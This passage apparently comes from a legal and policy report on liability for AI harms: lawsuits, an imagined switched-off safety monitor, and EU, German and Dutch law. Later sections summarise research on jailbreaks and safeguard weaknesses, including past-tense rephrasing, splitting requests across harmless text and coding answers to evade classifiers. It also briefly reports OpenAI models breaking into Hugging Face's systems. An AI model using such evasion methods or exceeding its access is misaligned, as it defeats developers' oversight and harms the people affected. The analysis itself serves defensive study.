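The parties then settled. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. According to Fortune (2026), the companies agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, did not disclose the terms, and did not admit liability in the filings. The court never decided whether a law against sexual exploitation can support a claim for a child's suicide.

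### Newer lawsuits

On October 16, 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. A family suing over a suicide may no longer need to rely on a law aimed at a different harm. SB 243 requires a protocol that addresses suicide, and the family could rely on it if the law covers the chatbot and the events took place after it came into force.

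In other suits, the victims never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That dispute, which is about ordinary negligence, shows that a claimant who does not need a statute may still have trouble establishing a duty.

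One case resembles the imagined overdose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

Medical licensing laws exist to protect patients from unqualified treatment, so they fit this death far better than a law about weapons would, but that may not be enough. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to treat a chiropractor's lack of a medical license as evidence of negligence, so the patient had to prove that the treatment itself was careless. A court that followed this reasoning would require the parents to prove that the schedule was bad, which would give them most of an ordinary negligence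 case anyway.

### Four versions of the monitor case

Suppose a large frontier developer in California promises in its SB 53 framework to run a monitor for chemical and biological weapons, and then switches it off. Whether a court would let an injured person recover depends on further facts about the monitor. The table applies only if the court treats a broken framework promise as a violation under section 669.

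| What happened | Would the monitor have prevented it? | Does leaving the monitor off raise the risk? | Presumption of carelessness? | Ordinary negligence for leaving it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose; the monitor would not have flagged the advice | No | Makes no difference | No | No |
| Overdose; the monitor would have flagged it by chance | Yes | Barely | No | Probably not |
| Overdose; the monitor regularly flags such advice | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the developer owed users care |
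| A user poisons one person with a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes | Depends on the size threshold | Yes, if the developer owed strangers care |

**If the monitor would not have flagged the advice**, the breach did not cause the injury. A developer that kept the conversation can show this by running the monitor on the reply. The user can still sue on other grounds, for example that the developer released the model knowing it often got doses wrong.

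**The monitor would have flagged the answer by chance.** Suppose the model answers a million questions about doses, and 1,000 of the answers are dangerous. A monitor that raises false alarms at random on 1 percent of replies would block about 10 of the dangerous answers and 9,990 of the safe ones. Leaving it off lets 10 more dangerous answers through, so the breach does raise the risk of an overdose, but only because the monitor blocks a random share of all replies. A judge would probably treat this as a coincidence, like the tree that fell on the speeding trolley in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*. No sensible developer would run such a monitor to prevent overdoses, so it is hard to call the developer careless towards this user for leaving the monitor off.

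**The monitor regularly flags such advice.** Now suppose it catches 60 percent of dangerous doses and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones, so it would block 600 of the 1,000 dangerous answers. Even if the developer had deleted the conversation, the user could argue that the monitor would more likely than not have caught the reply, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case.

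This case is like *Gorris*. The presumption probably fails on the third condition because legislators had weapons in mind. But the ordinary negligence claim is strong, since the developer had already built a tool that would have prevented most of these injuries. The developer's best defense is that the monitor would also have blocked nearly 20,000 safe answers, some of them to people who had nobody else to ask. A jury would have to weigh those lost answers against the overdoses. Fennell would ask the same question, and the purpose of SB 53 would not help answer it.

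**A user poisons one person with a chemical weapon.** The monitor exists to stop the model from helping with this, but a single victim is far below SB 53's size threshold. If a court reads that threshold as a limit on the harms the statute covers, the victim cannot use the presumption. Otherwise, the presumption should depend on what harm the model's help could have caused. A user who makes enough nerve agent to kill a crowd and poisons one neighbor has created a catastrophic risk, so the presumption should apply even though the resulting harm was small. It should not apply if the user only learned to put a toxic plant in a drink, because that creates no such risk.

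The attacker's crime should not relieve the developer of responsibility, because courts generally do not excuse a defendant when the crime is what the precaution was supposed to prevent. The victim would have a weaker claim in ordinary negligence than the users in the other versions, because a developer could deny that it owed any duty to a stranger, as OpenAI has in the Florida shooting case. The reasoning in *Garcia* would help the victim, since Conway relied on a Florida rule that a duty arises from creating a foreseeable risk to others.

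### Harms that no rule foresaw

Two legal scholars disagree about how courts should treat AI harms that legislators never considered. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for liability, with some qualifications. People can use the same model for tutoring, programming and medical advice, so any list of its dangers will soon be incomplete. Under negligence law, a court doesn't need such a list. It decides whether the developer took reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and it can do this even if no statute mentions the injury.

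Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law in two ways that matter for such injuries. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial or emotional losses, but he would allow them when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. And if a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly defies legitimate expectations of safe performance, he would let the claimant reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. For example, a user whose model recommended ten times the safe dose of a common medicine might be able to reach a jury without relying on a statute or showing which safeguard the developer should have used.

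Gabriel Weil would go further. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in 2027 that Ramakrishnan cites, he argues for strict liability for advanced AI, along with punitive damages. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would help claimants when no safety rule covers the harm, because they may be unable to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence better accounts for benefits that a developer creates but cannot charge for. A company that had to pay for every bad medical answer, and earned almost nothing from the good ones, might stop answering medical questions.

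Strict liability also has a purpose limit. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting at a logging site frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the company strictly liable, because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous due to the direct damage that debris and shock can do. If a court made AI developers strictly liable because their models might help cause a catastrophe, a developer could argue that an overdose was outside that danger too. Weil's approach would help the user only if the court described the danger of advanced AI broadly enough to include bad advice.

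Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. In the third version of the monitor case, the user's best evidence would be a test in which the developer found that its weapons monitor also catches dangerous doses, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company never to run that test. Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. The user would no longer need the test result to prove carelessness, but could still use it to help prove that the missing monitor caused the injury. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are looking for these risks.

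## How does European law treat a breach that causes a different harm?

European lawmakers usually write the protective-purpose limit into the rule itself, as California's legislature did in its Evidence Code. The judges in *Gorris v Scott*, by contrast, had to read the limit into an order that did not mention it. A European claimant whose harm falls outside a rule's purpose can therefore seldom dispute that the limit exists, but may have another claim that does not depend on it.

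Suppose an AI provider must reduce systemic risks under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and identifies large-scale cyberattacks as one of them. It builds a monitor that halts its AI agents if they start deleting files in bulk, then switches the monitor off to save money. Assume this breaches Article 55. A user asks an agent to sort the family photographs on her laptop, and the agent deletes them all. The monitor would have stopped it after the first few. The breach was a but-for cause of her loss and raised the risk of such losses, but the duty was aimed at much larger dangers.

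### The Product Liability Directive

The most important European text for this user is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a product liability law from 1985, requires no proof of carelessness and expressly counts software as a product. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect in any of three situations:

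- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered";
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Only the presumption based on a breach depends on the purpose of a rule. The manufacturer can rebut all three.

The provider could first argue that Article 55 is not a product safety requirement, because it regulates how a company tests and manages its models rather than what features a model must have. The user would then have to address the rule's purpose. The wording of Article 10 may help her, because it refers to the risk of the damage, whereas California's section 669 refers to the nature of the "occurrence". She could argue that, since cyberattacks destroy data, a duty to prevent them is intended to protect against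 the loss of data, however the loss comes about. The same reasoning would have given the owner of the sheep in *Gorris* an argument, because disease and storms both kill sheep.

The provider would answer that Article 55 covers only dangers that can spread widely, and a mistake on one laptop is not such a danger. This seems the better reading, unless the same fault was deleting files for a great many users. But no court has yet interpreted the condition, and the directive's preamble gives some support to a looser reading. It says courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. Logging does not itself prevent accidents, so lawmakers may not have meant the condition very strictly.

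The user could also rely on Article 7, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety "required under Union or national law". Article 7 does not mention purpose, but if every breach of a safety requirement made a product defective outright, the condition in Article 10 would have no effect. A court would therefore probably reject this argument.

The user does not need to rely on the breach. An agent that deletes photographs when its owner asks it to sort them has obviously malfunctioned, so a court should presume a defect regardless of Article 55's purpose. It should also presume causation, because lost files are the kind of damage that defect would be expected to cause. If the provider disputes any of this, she can ask the court to order disclosure of its test results, provided she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible.

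Her compensation may still be small. The directive covers destroyed data only if the owner did not use them for professional purposes, so a wedding photographer who lost clients' pictures would get nothing under it. It covers financial losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, but each country decides whether to compensate sentimental losses.

### When the new rules apply

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9. Products already on the market by December 8 stay under the older law. Developers update their models often, so courts may have to decide when an update amounts to a new product.

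Each member state must also put the directive into national law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, the justice ministry took comments on its draft until November 12, but by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

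A delay in implementing the directive matters because a directive is addressed to governments and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria acts, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and an Austrian user may have trouble claiming for lost data.

Member states generally cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient, so no country can drop the condition about purpose. Countries may differ more on a separate presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving a technically complex case. This presumption does not depend on a rule's purpose. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for it, which might not be compatible with the directive.

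### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers only natural persons and certain kinds of damage. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the *AI Liability Directive*, which would have covered any type of victim and any type of damage. It would have left each country to define fault but made it easier for claimants to prove that a company's mistake led an opaque AI system to produce a particular output.

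Draft Article 4 would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume a causal link between the breach and the AI system's output. In the wording reproduced by EU Monitor, the defendant had to have breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred", and it had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant still had to prove that the output led to the damage.

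The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a version updated to match the final AI Act, gives examples in its preamble. The presumption can apply if someone ignores instructions for use that are meant to prevent injuries and a person is injured. It cannot apply to a claim for physical injury if the breach was a provider's failure to file required documents with the authorities.

Making a presumption about causation depend on a rule's purpose is odd, especially as the draft already had a separate condition for likelihood. The purpose condition therefore mainly served to limit liability, as it does in *Gorris*. The example of a failure to file documents does not show why the condition was needed, because the same preamble says that such a failure could not be considered likely to have influenced an AI system's output.

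The owner of the photographs would probably not have benefited from the draft. The word "directly" makes it harder to argue that a duty about systemic risk exists to protect one person's files. She would also have had to convince the court that proving causation was excessively difficult, because software that sorts photographs is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The user who took an overdose on a model's advice would have been even less likely to benefit, because the preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a person then decides to act on it.

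The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) quotes its reason, "No foreseeable agreement". The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance had criticized European regulation at a summit in Paris, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal's prospects were already poor. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on October 6, 2025, after a Commission meeting in July.

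Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument had some merit, since the draft let countries keep rules more generous to claimants. But in 2022 the Commission had defended the proposal as a way to reduce fragmentation, and without it claimants still face 27 different systems of fault-based liability.

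The withdrawal matters most to businesses. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the directive had already applied, because Hugging Face is a company. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate that October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, and one Green member wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not provide for compensation, so without a new law injured people would have to rely on product liability and national law.

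### Germany's protective laws

The Product Liability Directive leaves national claims on other grounds intact. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code requires anyone who culpably breaches a law intended to protect another person (a *Schutzgesetz*, or protective law) to compensate that person. Courts check that lawmakers meant the law to protect individuals, not only the public, and that its protection covers the claimant, the interest harmed and the kind of danger. They also consider whether a private claim would fit the wider system of liability.

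The diesel emissions scandal shows how hard it can be to decide whom a European product rule protects. Carmakers sold vehicles with software that weakened emission controls in ordinary driving. Buyers claimed they had paid too much, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that the EU's rules on vehicle approval did not protect that financial interest. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. It relied partly on the certificate that manufacturers must supply with each car to assure the buyer that it meets EU rules. Three months later the German court changed its position and allowed buyers to recover 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price, even if the carmaker had only been negligent.

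Lawyers disagree about which duties in the AI Act are protective laws. The best candidates are its bans on certain practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and its requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and accuracy, because these protect identifiable people, including patients and job applicants. Duties to register a system or keep paperwork are much weaker candidates. Those who doubt that the Act creates any protective laws can point out that it relies on regulators and fines. They can also cite the preamble to the 2022 liability proposal, where the European Commission wrote that such safety requirements "address societal concerns" and "do not provide individual relief".

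That passage is weaker evidence than it looks. It explains that the AI Act contains no right to compensation, which is true of many protective laws. The proposal also allowed a breach of the AI Act to support its presumption, which would have made little sense if none of the Act's duties were meant to protect individuals.

It is still hard to say whether Article 55 is a protective law. Systemic risks include harm to health and fundamental rights, which belong to individuals, and even a large disaster consists of injuries to individual people. But the duty applies only to large-scale dangers, and it does not require the provider to give each user anything like the carmaker's certificate. Even if a court accepted Article 55 as a protective law, it would probably not cover the accidental deletion of one person's photographs.

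The user could sue under section 823(1), which covers careless damage to property and certain other rights. If the agent deletes files from her own laptop, that can count as damage to the disk, but the section is harder to apply to files in a company's data center. German courts also limit these claims by purpose, but the purpose they consider is that of the ordinary duty of care. A duty to keep an agent from destroying its user's files clearly covers this loss.

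### Dutch relativity and the *Duwbak Linda*

Article 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code applies the protective-purpose limit to wrongful acts in general. A person who breaches a norm owes no compensation if the norm does not serve to protect against damage like the claimant's. Dutch lawyers call this requirement relativity, because conduct can be wrongful in relation to one person or loss but not another.

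The leading case concerned the *Linda*, a push barge that had an official inspection certificate but was unsound. It capsized and damaged other people's property. The owners sued the Dutch State, arguing that a proper inspection would have revealed the barge's condition. In May 2004 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a court must look at the purpose of the norm to decide which people it protects, against which damage, and against which ways of causing it. The claim failed because the inspection rules existed to promote the safety of shipping in general, not to protect the individual financial interests of third parties who suffered a loss because an inspector had missed a defect.

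*Duwbak Linda* goes further than *Gorris* because it rejected a claim over an accident caused by an unsafe barge, which one would expect ship inspections to prevent. In *Gorris*, the rule was aimed at disease and the harm was drowning. The claim in *Duwbak Linda* failed because the court thought the inspection rules served the public interest in safe shipping, not the finances of particular people. The court may have reached that result more easily because the defendant was the State, which had not sent out the barge and might otherwise have had to pay an almost unlimited group of people. An AI provider is more like the barge's owner, since it releases the model and profits from it.

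The owner of the photographs would have to satisfy all three parts of the court's test. Data loss may be among the kinds of damage Article 55 addresses, but the provider did not build its monitor to guard against clumsy agents. Her claim based on Article 55 would therefore probably fail.

Under Dutch law, she could use the breach in another way. In a 1958 case, dentists sued a man who was practicing without the required qualification and taking their patients. The licensing law protected patients' health rather than dentists' incomes, but the Supreme Court held that breaking it could help show a breach of an unwritten duty of care towards the dentists. The user could likewise argue that a provider owes unwritten duties to the people who let its agents handle their files, and that the provider breached those duties by switching off a working monitor.

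### The same loss in a real attack

If a criminal instead used the provider's agents to wipe a million laptops, including this user's, she would lose the same photographs, but the harm would be of the kind that Article 55 is meant to prevent.

| Claim or presumption | An agent deletes the photographs by mistake | A criminal wipes a million laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Defect presumed from the breach (Product Liability Directive) | Probably not | Yes, if Article 55 is a product safety requirement |
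| Causation presumed (withdrawn AI Liability Directive) | Probably not | Perhaps, if the duty "directly" protects users |
| German protective-law claim | Probably not | Only if Article 55 protects individuals |
| Dutch claim for breach of Article 55 | Probably not | Uncertain after *Duwbak Linda* |

The German and Dutch claims could fail even here, because a court may decide that lawmakers wrote the duty for society as a whole. The user would have a better chance under the Product Liability Directive, which does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. But she would need to show that the agents were defective. An agent that carries out a criminal's instructions has not obviously malfunctioned, so the presumption based on the breach could matter more here than when the agent deleted her photographs by mistake.

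## Do safeguards against one kind of misuse leave other kinds open?

The earlier examples made different assumptions about whether a weapons monitor would also catch dangerous medical advice. Tests of real safeguards mostly suggest that a safeguard aimed at one danger does little about others. An expert who tries for hours without getting a model to help with biological weapons may get past its safeguards on another subject within minutes. Some safeguards protect more widely, but often because they block too much, and developers then try to narrow them.

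### How long a safeguard holds out

The best comparison comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its staff test advanced models by posing as attackers, a practice called red-teaming. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. They measure a safeguard's strength by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

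The red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but some systems took far longer to break than others. They compared two leading models released six months apart. Getting the older one to help with biological misuse took 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

The time experts needed to jailbreak a single model also depended on the subject of the request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

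The institute offers two explanations. Companies sometimes add a monitoring model that looks for only one category of request, so the others have weaker defenses. Some categories are also easier to block because they have fewer legitimate uses. A company can refuse most questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without upsetting many customers, but people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Protection was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

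These times measure how hard it is to get an answer, and the institute warns that the answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice. A novice would also need longer than an expert to find a jailbreak. The tests concern people trying to get around a safeguard. The user who took an overdose on a model's advice was asking an honest question, so the 10-minute figure does not show how often models give bad medical advice.

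The comparison also depends on the developer controlling the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### Refusal training and its blind spots

Before developers began adding specialized monitors, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an explanation for uneven protection. It proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. One, which it called "competing objectives," is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict.

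The other reason, "mismatched generalization," is more relevant here. Refusal training uses far less material than the training that gives a model its general abilities, so the model can understand and answer requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that a model may refuse to explain how to do something dangerous but answer when asked how people did it in the past. The study reports that refusal training carries over well from one language to another, and to some ways of encoding text, but poorly from one tense to another. The researchers suspected that models represent an idea in much the same way in different languages but have to represent the past and the present differently.

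Adding past-tense examples to the training taught models to refuse these questions too. The models could already detect the danger, and their original training examples had not covered past-tense phrasing. This is encouraging, but a developer can add examples only for gaps that someone has noticed.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this idea by relating different jailbreaks to the domains of language that a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. The researchers hypothesized that a combination takes the model further from its training examples than any single technique does, and they report that the test supported the mismatch explanation.

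A more capable model does not seem to be much better at recognizing that an oddly worded request is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute took attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition covering many kinds of malicious request, and compared how often they succeeded against each model with that model's score on a difficult science test. The scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses, which would also explain why the subjects that companies worry about most are the best protected.

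Most of these experiments vary the wording of a request but not the kind of harm. They show that a model trained to refuse a question about explosives in English will often refuse it in Spanish. The institute's comparison of categories is better evidence of whether the model will also refuse to help with fraud.

### How to build a safeguard for one danger

Anthropic's answer to the weakness of refusal training was to add classifiers for particular dangers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

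1. *Define the harm.* The developers write a "constitution," a list in plain language of prohibited and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the prohibited list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.
2. *Generate examples.* A model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
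3. *Vary the examples.* Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
4. *Train the classifiers.* One classifier learns to judge users' requests and another to judge the main model's answers. The developers add a large stock of ordinary material so that the classifiers raise fewer false alarms.
5. *Monitor conversations.* As the main model writes, the output classifier repeatedly estimates P(harmful | text so far), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer midway.

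The permitted list is as important as the prohibited one, because the classifiers learn from it not to flag neighboring subjects. It also makes them less likely to catch harms they weren't built to detect. A classifier trained to treat talk of common medications as harmless would probably not flag an ordinary medicine at the wrong dose.

The researchers first tested a version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to try to break it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. Over more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a technique that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

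An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against a model that had only refusal training, compared with less than 5 percent after the researchers added the classifiers. The tests included techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training examples, so the protection carried over to unfamiliar kinds of attack. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 percent. False alarms rose more for questions about chemistry.

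The researchers also tested a sample of the attacks people had tried on the first version against several setups. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14 percent against one with refusal training, and 0.5 percent when both classifiers were added. The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training, because people had written these attacks to get past the classifiers and had often made the questions sound innocent. Even so, it suggests that most of the protection came from the classifiers, which covered only weapons. On any other subject, the same model would have to rely mainly on its refusal training.

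Protection varied within the weapons category too. Only four of the 113 jailbreak reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The test covered only conversations with a chatbot, so it does not show how well the classifiers would work on an agent that carries out tasks.

### A cheaper and more selective version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two types of attack that could get past the original design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier reading the answer alone did not flag it. Both types tend to make the model less capable. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32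 percent under another.

The researchers first replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier," which evaluates each answer together with the request. To save money, they then added a cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. Finally, they replaced the cheaper classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. Because the probe reuses those numbers, it costs almost nothing to run. The final system sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier and combines the scores from the probe and the classifier to make its decision.

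The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
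| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker, because the comparison rests on one serious jailbreak of the final design and two of the exchange classifier. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

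Such a low refusal rate limits how much a weapons classifier can reduce other harms. At 0.05 percent, it stops 500 exchanges in every million. If 50,000 of that million were about health, the classifier would stop only 1 percent of them even if every refusal fell on a health exchange. It could catch a rare kind of dangerous answer that resembled weapons content, but it could do little about a common harm, such as slightly wrong advice given to thousands of people.

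### What Anthropic left out on purpose

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a version of these classifiers, as part of a package of measures it calls AI Safety Level 3. The package is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, and adopted the measures as a precaution.

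In its announcement, Anthropic was unusually clear about the limits of the package. The measures against misuse do not aim to:

- deal with problems unrelated to these weapons;
- defend against jailbreaks that are not universal;
- stop people from obtaining single facts that are commonly available, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the last two limits. Making such a weapon is a long process that can fail at many points, so most of the danger comes from a model that helps repeatedly over a long time. Someone who extracts one fact, or finds a trick that works on one question, is not much closer to a weapon.

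The package excludes unrelated problems because the framework behind it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Anthropic did not treat fraud or harassment as acceptable, but it had not designed its measures against them to withstand the same persistent attacks.

The weapons category also had a gap. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the others. The package was therefore meant to prevent people from getting help with chemical weapons, but its main safeguard didn't cover them. A court that looked only at the package's stated purpose would miss this gap, as would a user who assumed that a "weapons" safeguard covered all weapons.

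### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's current models show how precisely a developer can choose what to restrict. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted through a life sciences program or a cybersecurity program. Outside those two fields, the products presumably respond to misuse in much the same way.

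Test scores suggest that Fable's safeguards seldom interfere outside the areas they target. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a separate Mythos score where the safeguards affect the result. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos scores. For coding, business tasks and general computer use, it reports a single figure. These tests measure how much useful work the safeguards prevent, so they are only indirect evidence about other kinds of misuse. But safeguards that rarely interfere with business tasks are unlikely to stop much business fraud.

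A developer can also change what a safeguard blocks. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the change had cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent. People could now get help with symptoms and laboratory results, while the classifier still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

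Anthropic explains the difference with the idea of a safety margin, a band of requests that are very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request past the classifier by disguising it as innocent. It also blocks material unrelated to weapons, where spillover is most likely. The margin was widest when Fable 5 launched. When Anthropic narrowed it, users got more help with their health but lost any accidental protection the wider margin had given them.

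That protection may never have been very effective. When the classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 didn't refuse but passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model that would be less useful to someone making a weapon. If a user had asked Fable 5 in June about a dose of medicine, the classifier would probably have flagged the question and Opus 5 would have answered it. A less capable model may be more likely to give a patient the wrong dose. A court asking whether the safeguard would have prevented an overdose would therefore need to know both whether the system flagged the request and what it did next.

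Developers can widen a margin again when a danger grows. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. It accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work.

### Evidence that protection carries over

Some findings suggest that safeguards can also block misuse they were not designed to stop. Anthropic did not design its 2025 safeguards to keep people from learning single facts, but it reported that they "often do prevent this." Its example was a fact about a chemical weapon, at a time when the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The classifiers may have reacted to material outside their subject, or the model's ordinary refusal training may have blocked the request. Only a test with the classifiers switched off could distinguish between these explanations.

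A safeguard may also spill over to other misuse by blocking the ways people hide their requests. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model, since a coded answer could get past the output classifier. A fraudster who used a similar code could plausibly be blocked too, but the red-teamers' questions were all about weapons, so their results don't show how often this happens.

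What a safeguard blocks also depends on how the company arranges its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a quick filter to detect whether a conversation is about biology, and sends only the biology conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. The first filter would pick up many medical questions, but the user would still receive the answer unless the second classifier, which has a narrower target, judged it harmful.

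Protection carries over more reliably when the harm stays the same and only the method of attack changes. When someone discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a model generate many similar ones and train a classifier on them. Its research found that this greatly reduces the success of attacks like the original and, to a lesser extent, of unfamiliar ones. Refusal training similarly carries over between languages.

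Comparing Fable and Mythos would be a good way to test whether safeguards against one kind of misuse affect how a model handles other kinds. Researchers could give both products the same requests about fraud, harassment or medicine and compare the answers. Because the underlying model is the same, a consistent difference would probably come from the safeguards. Researchers would need to check which safeguards each vetted organization had, and to count an answer from a weaker model separately from a refusal.

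### Choices and failures

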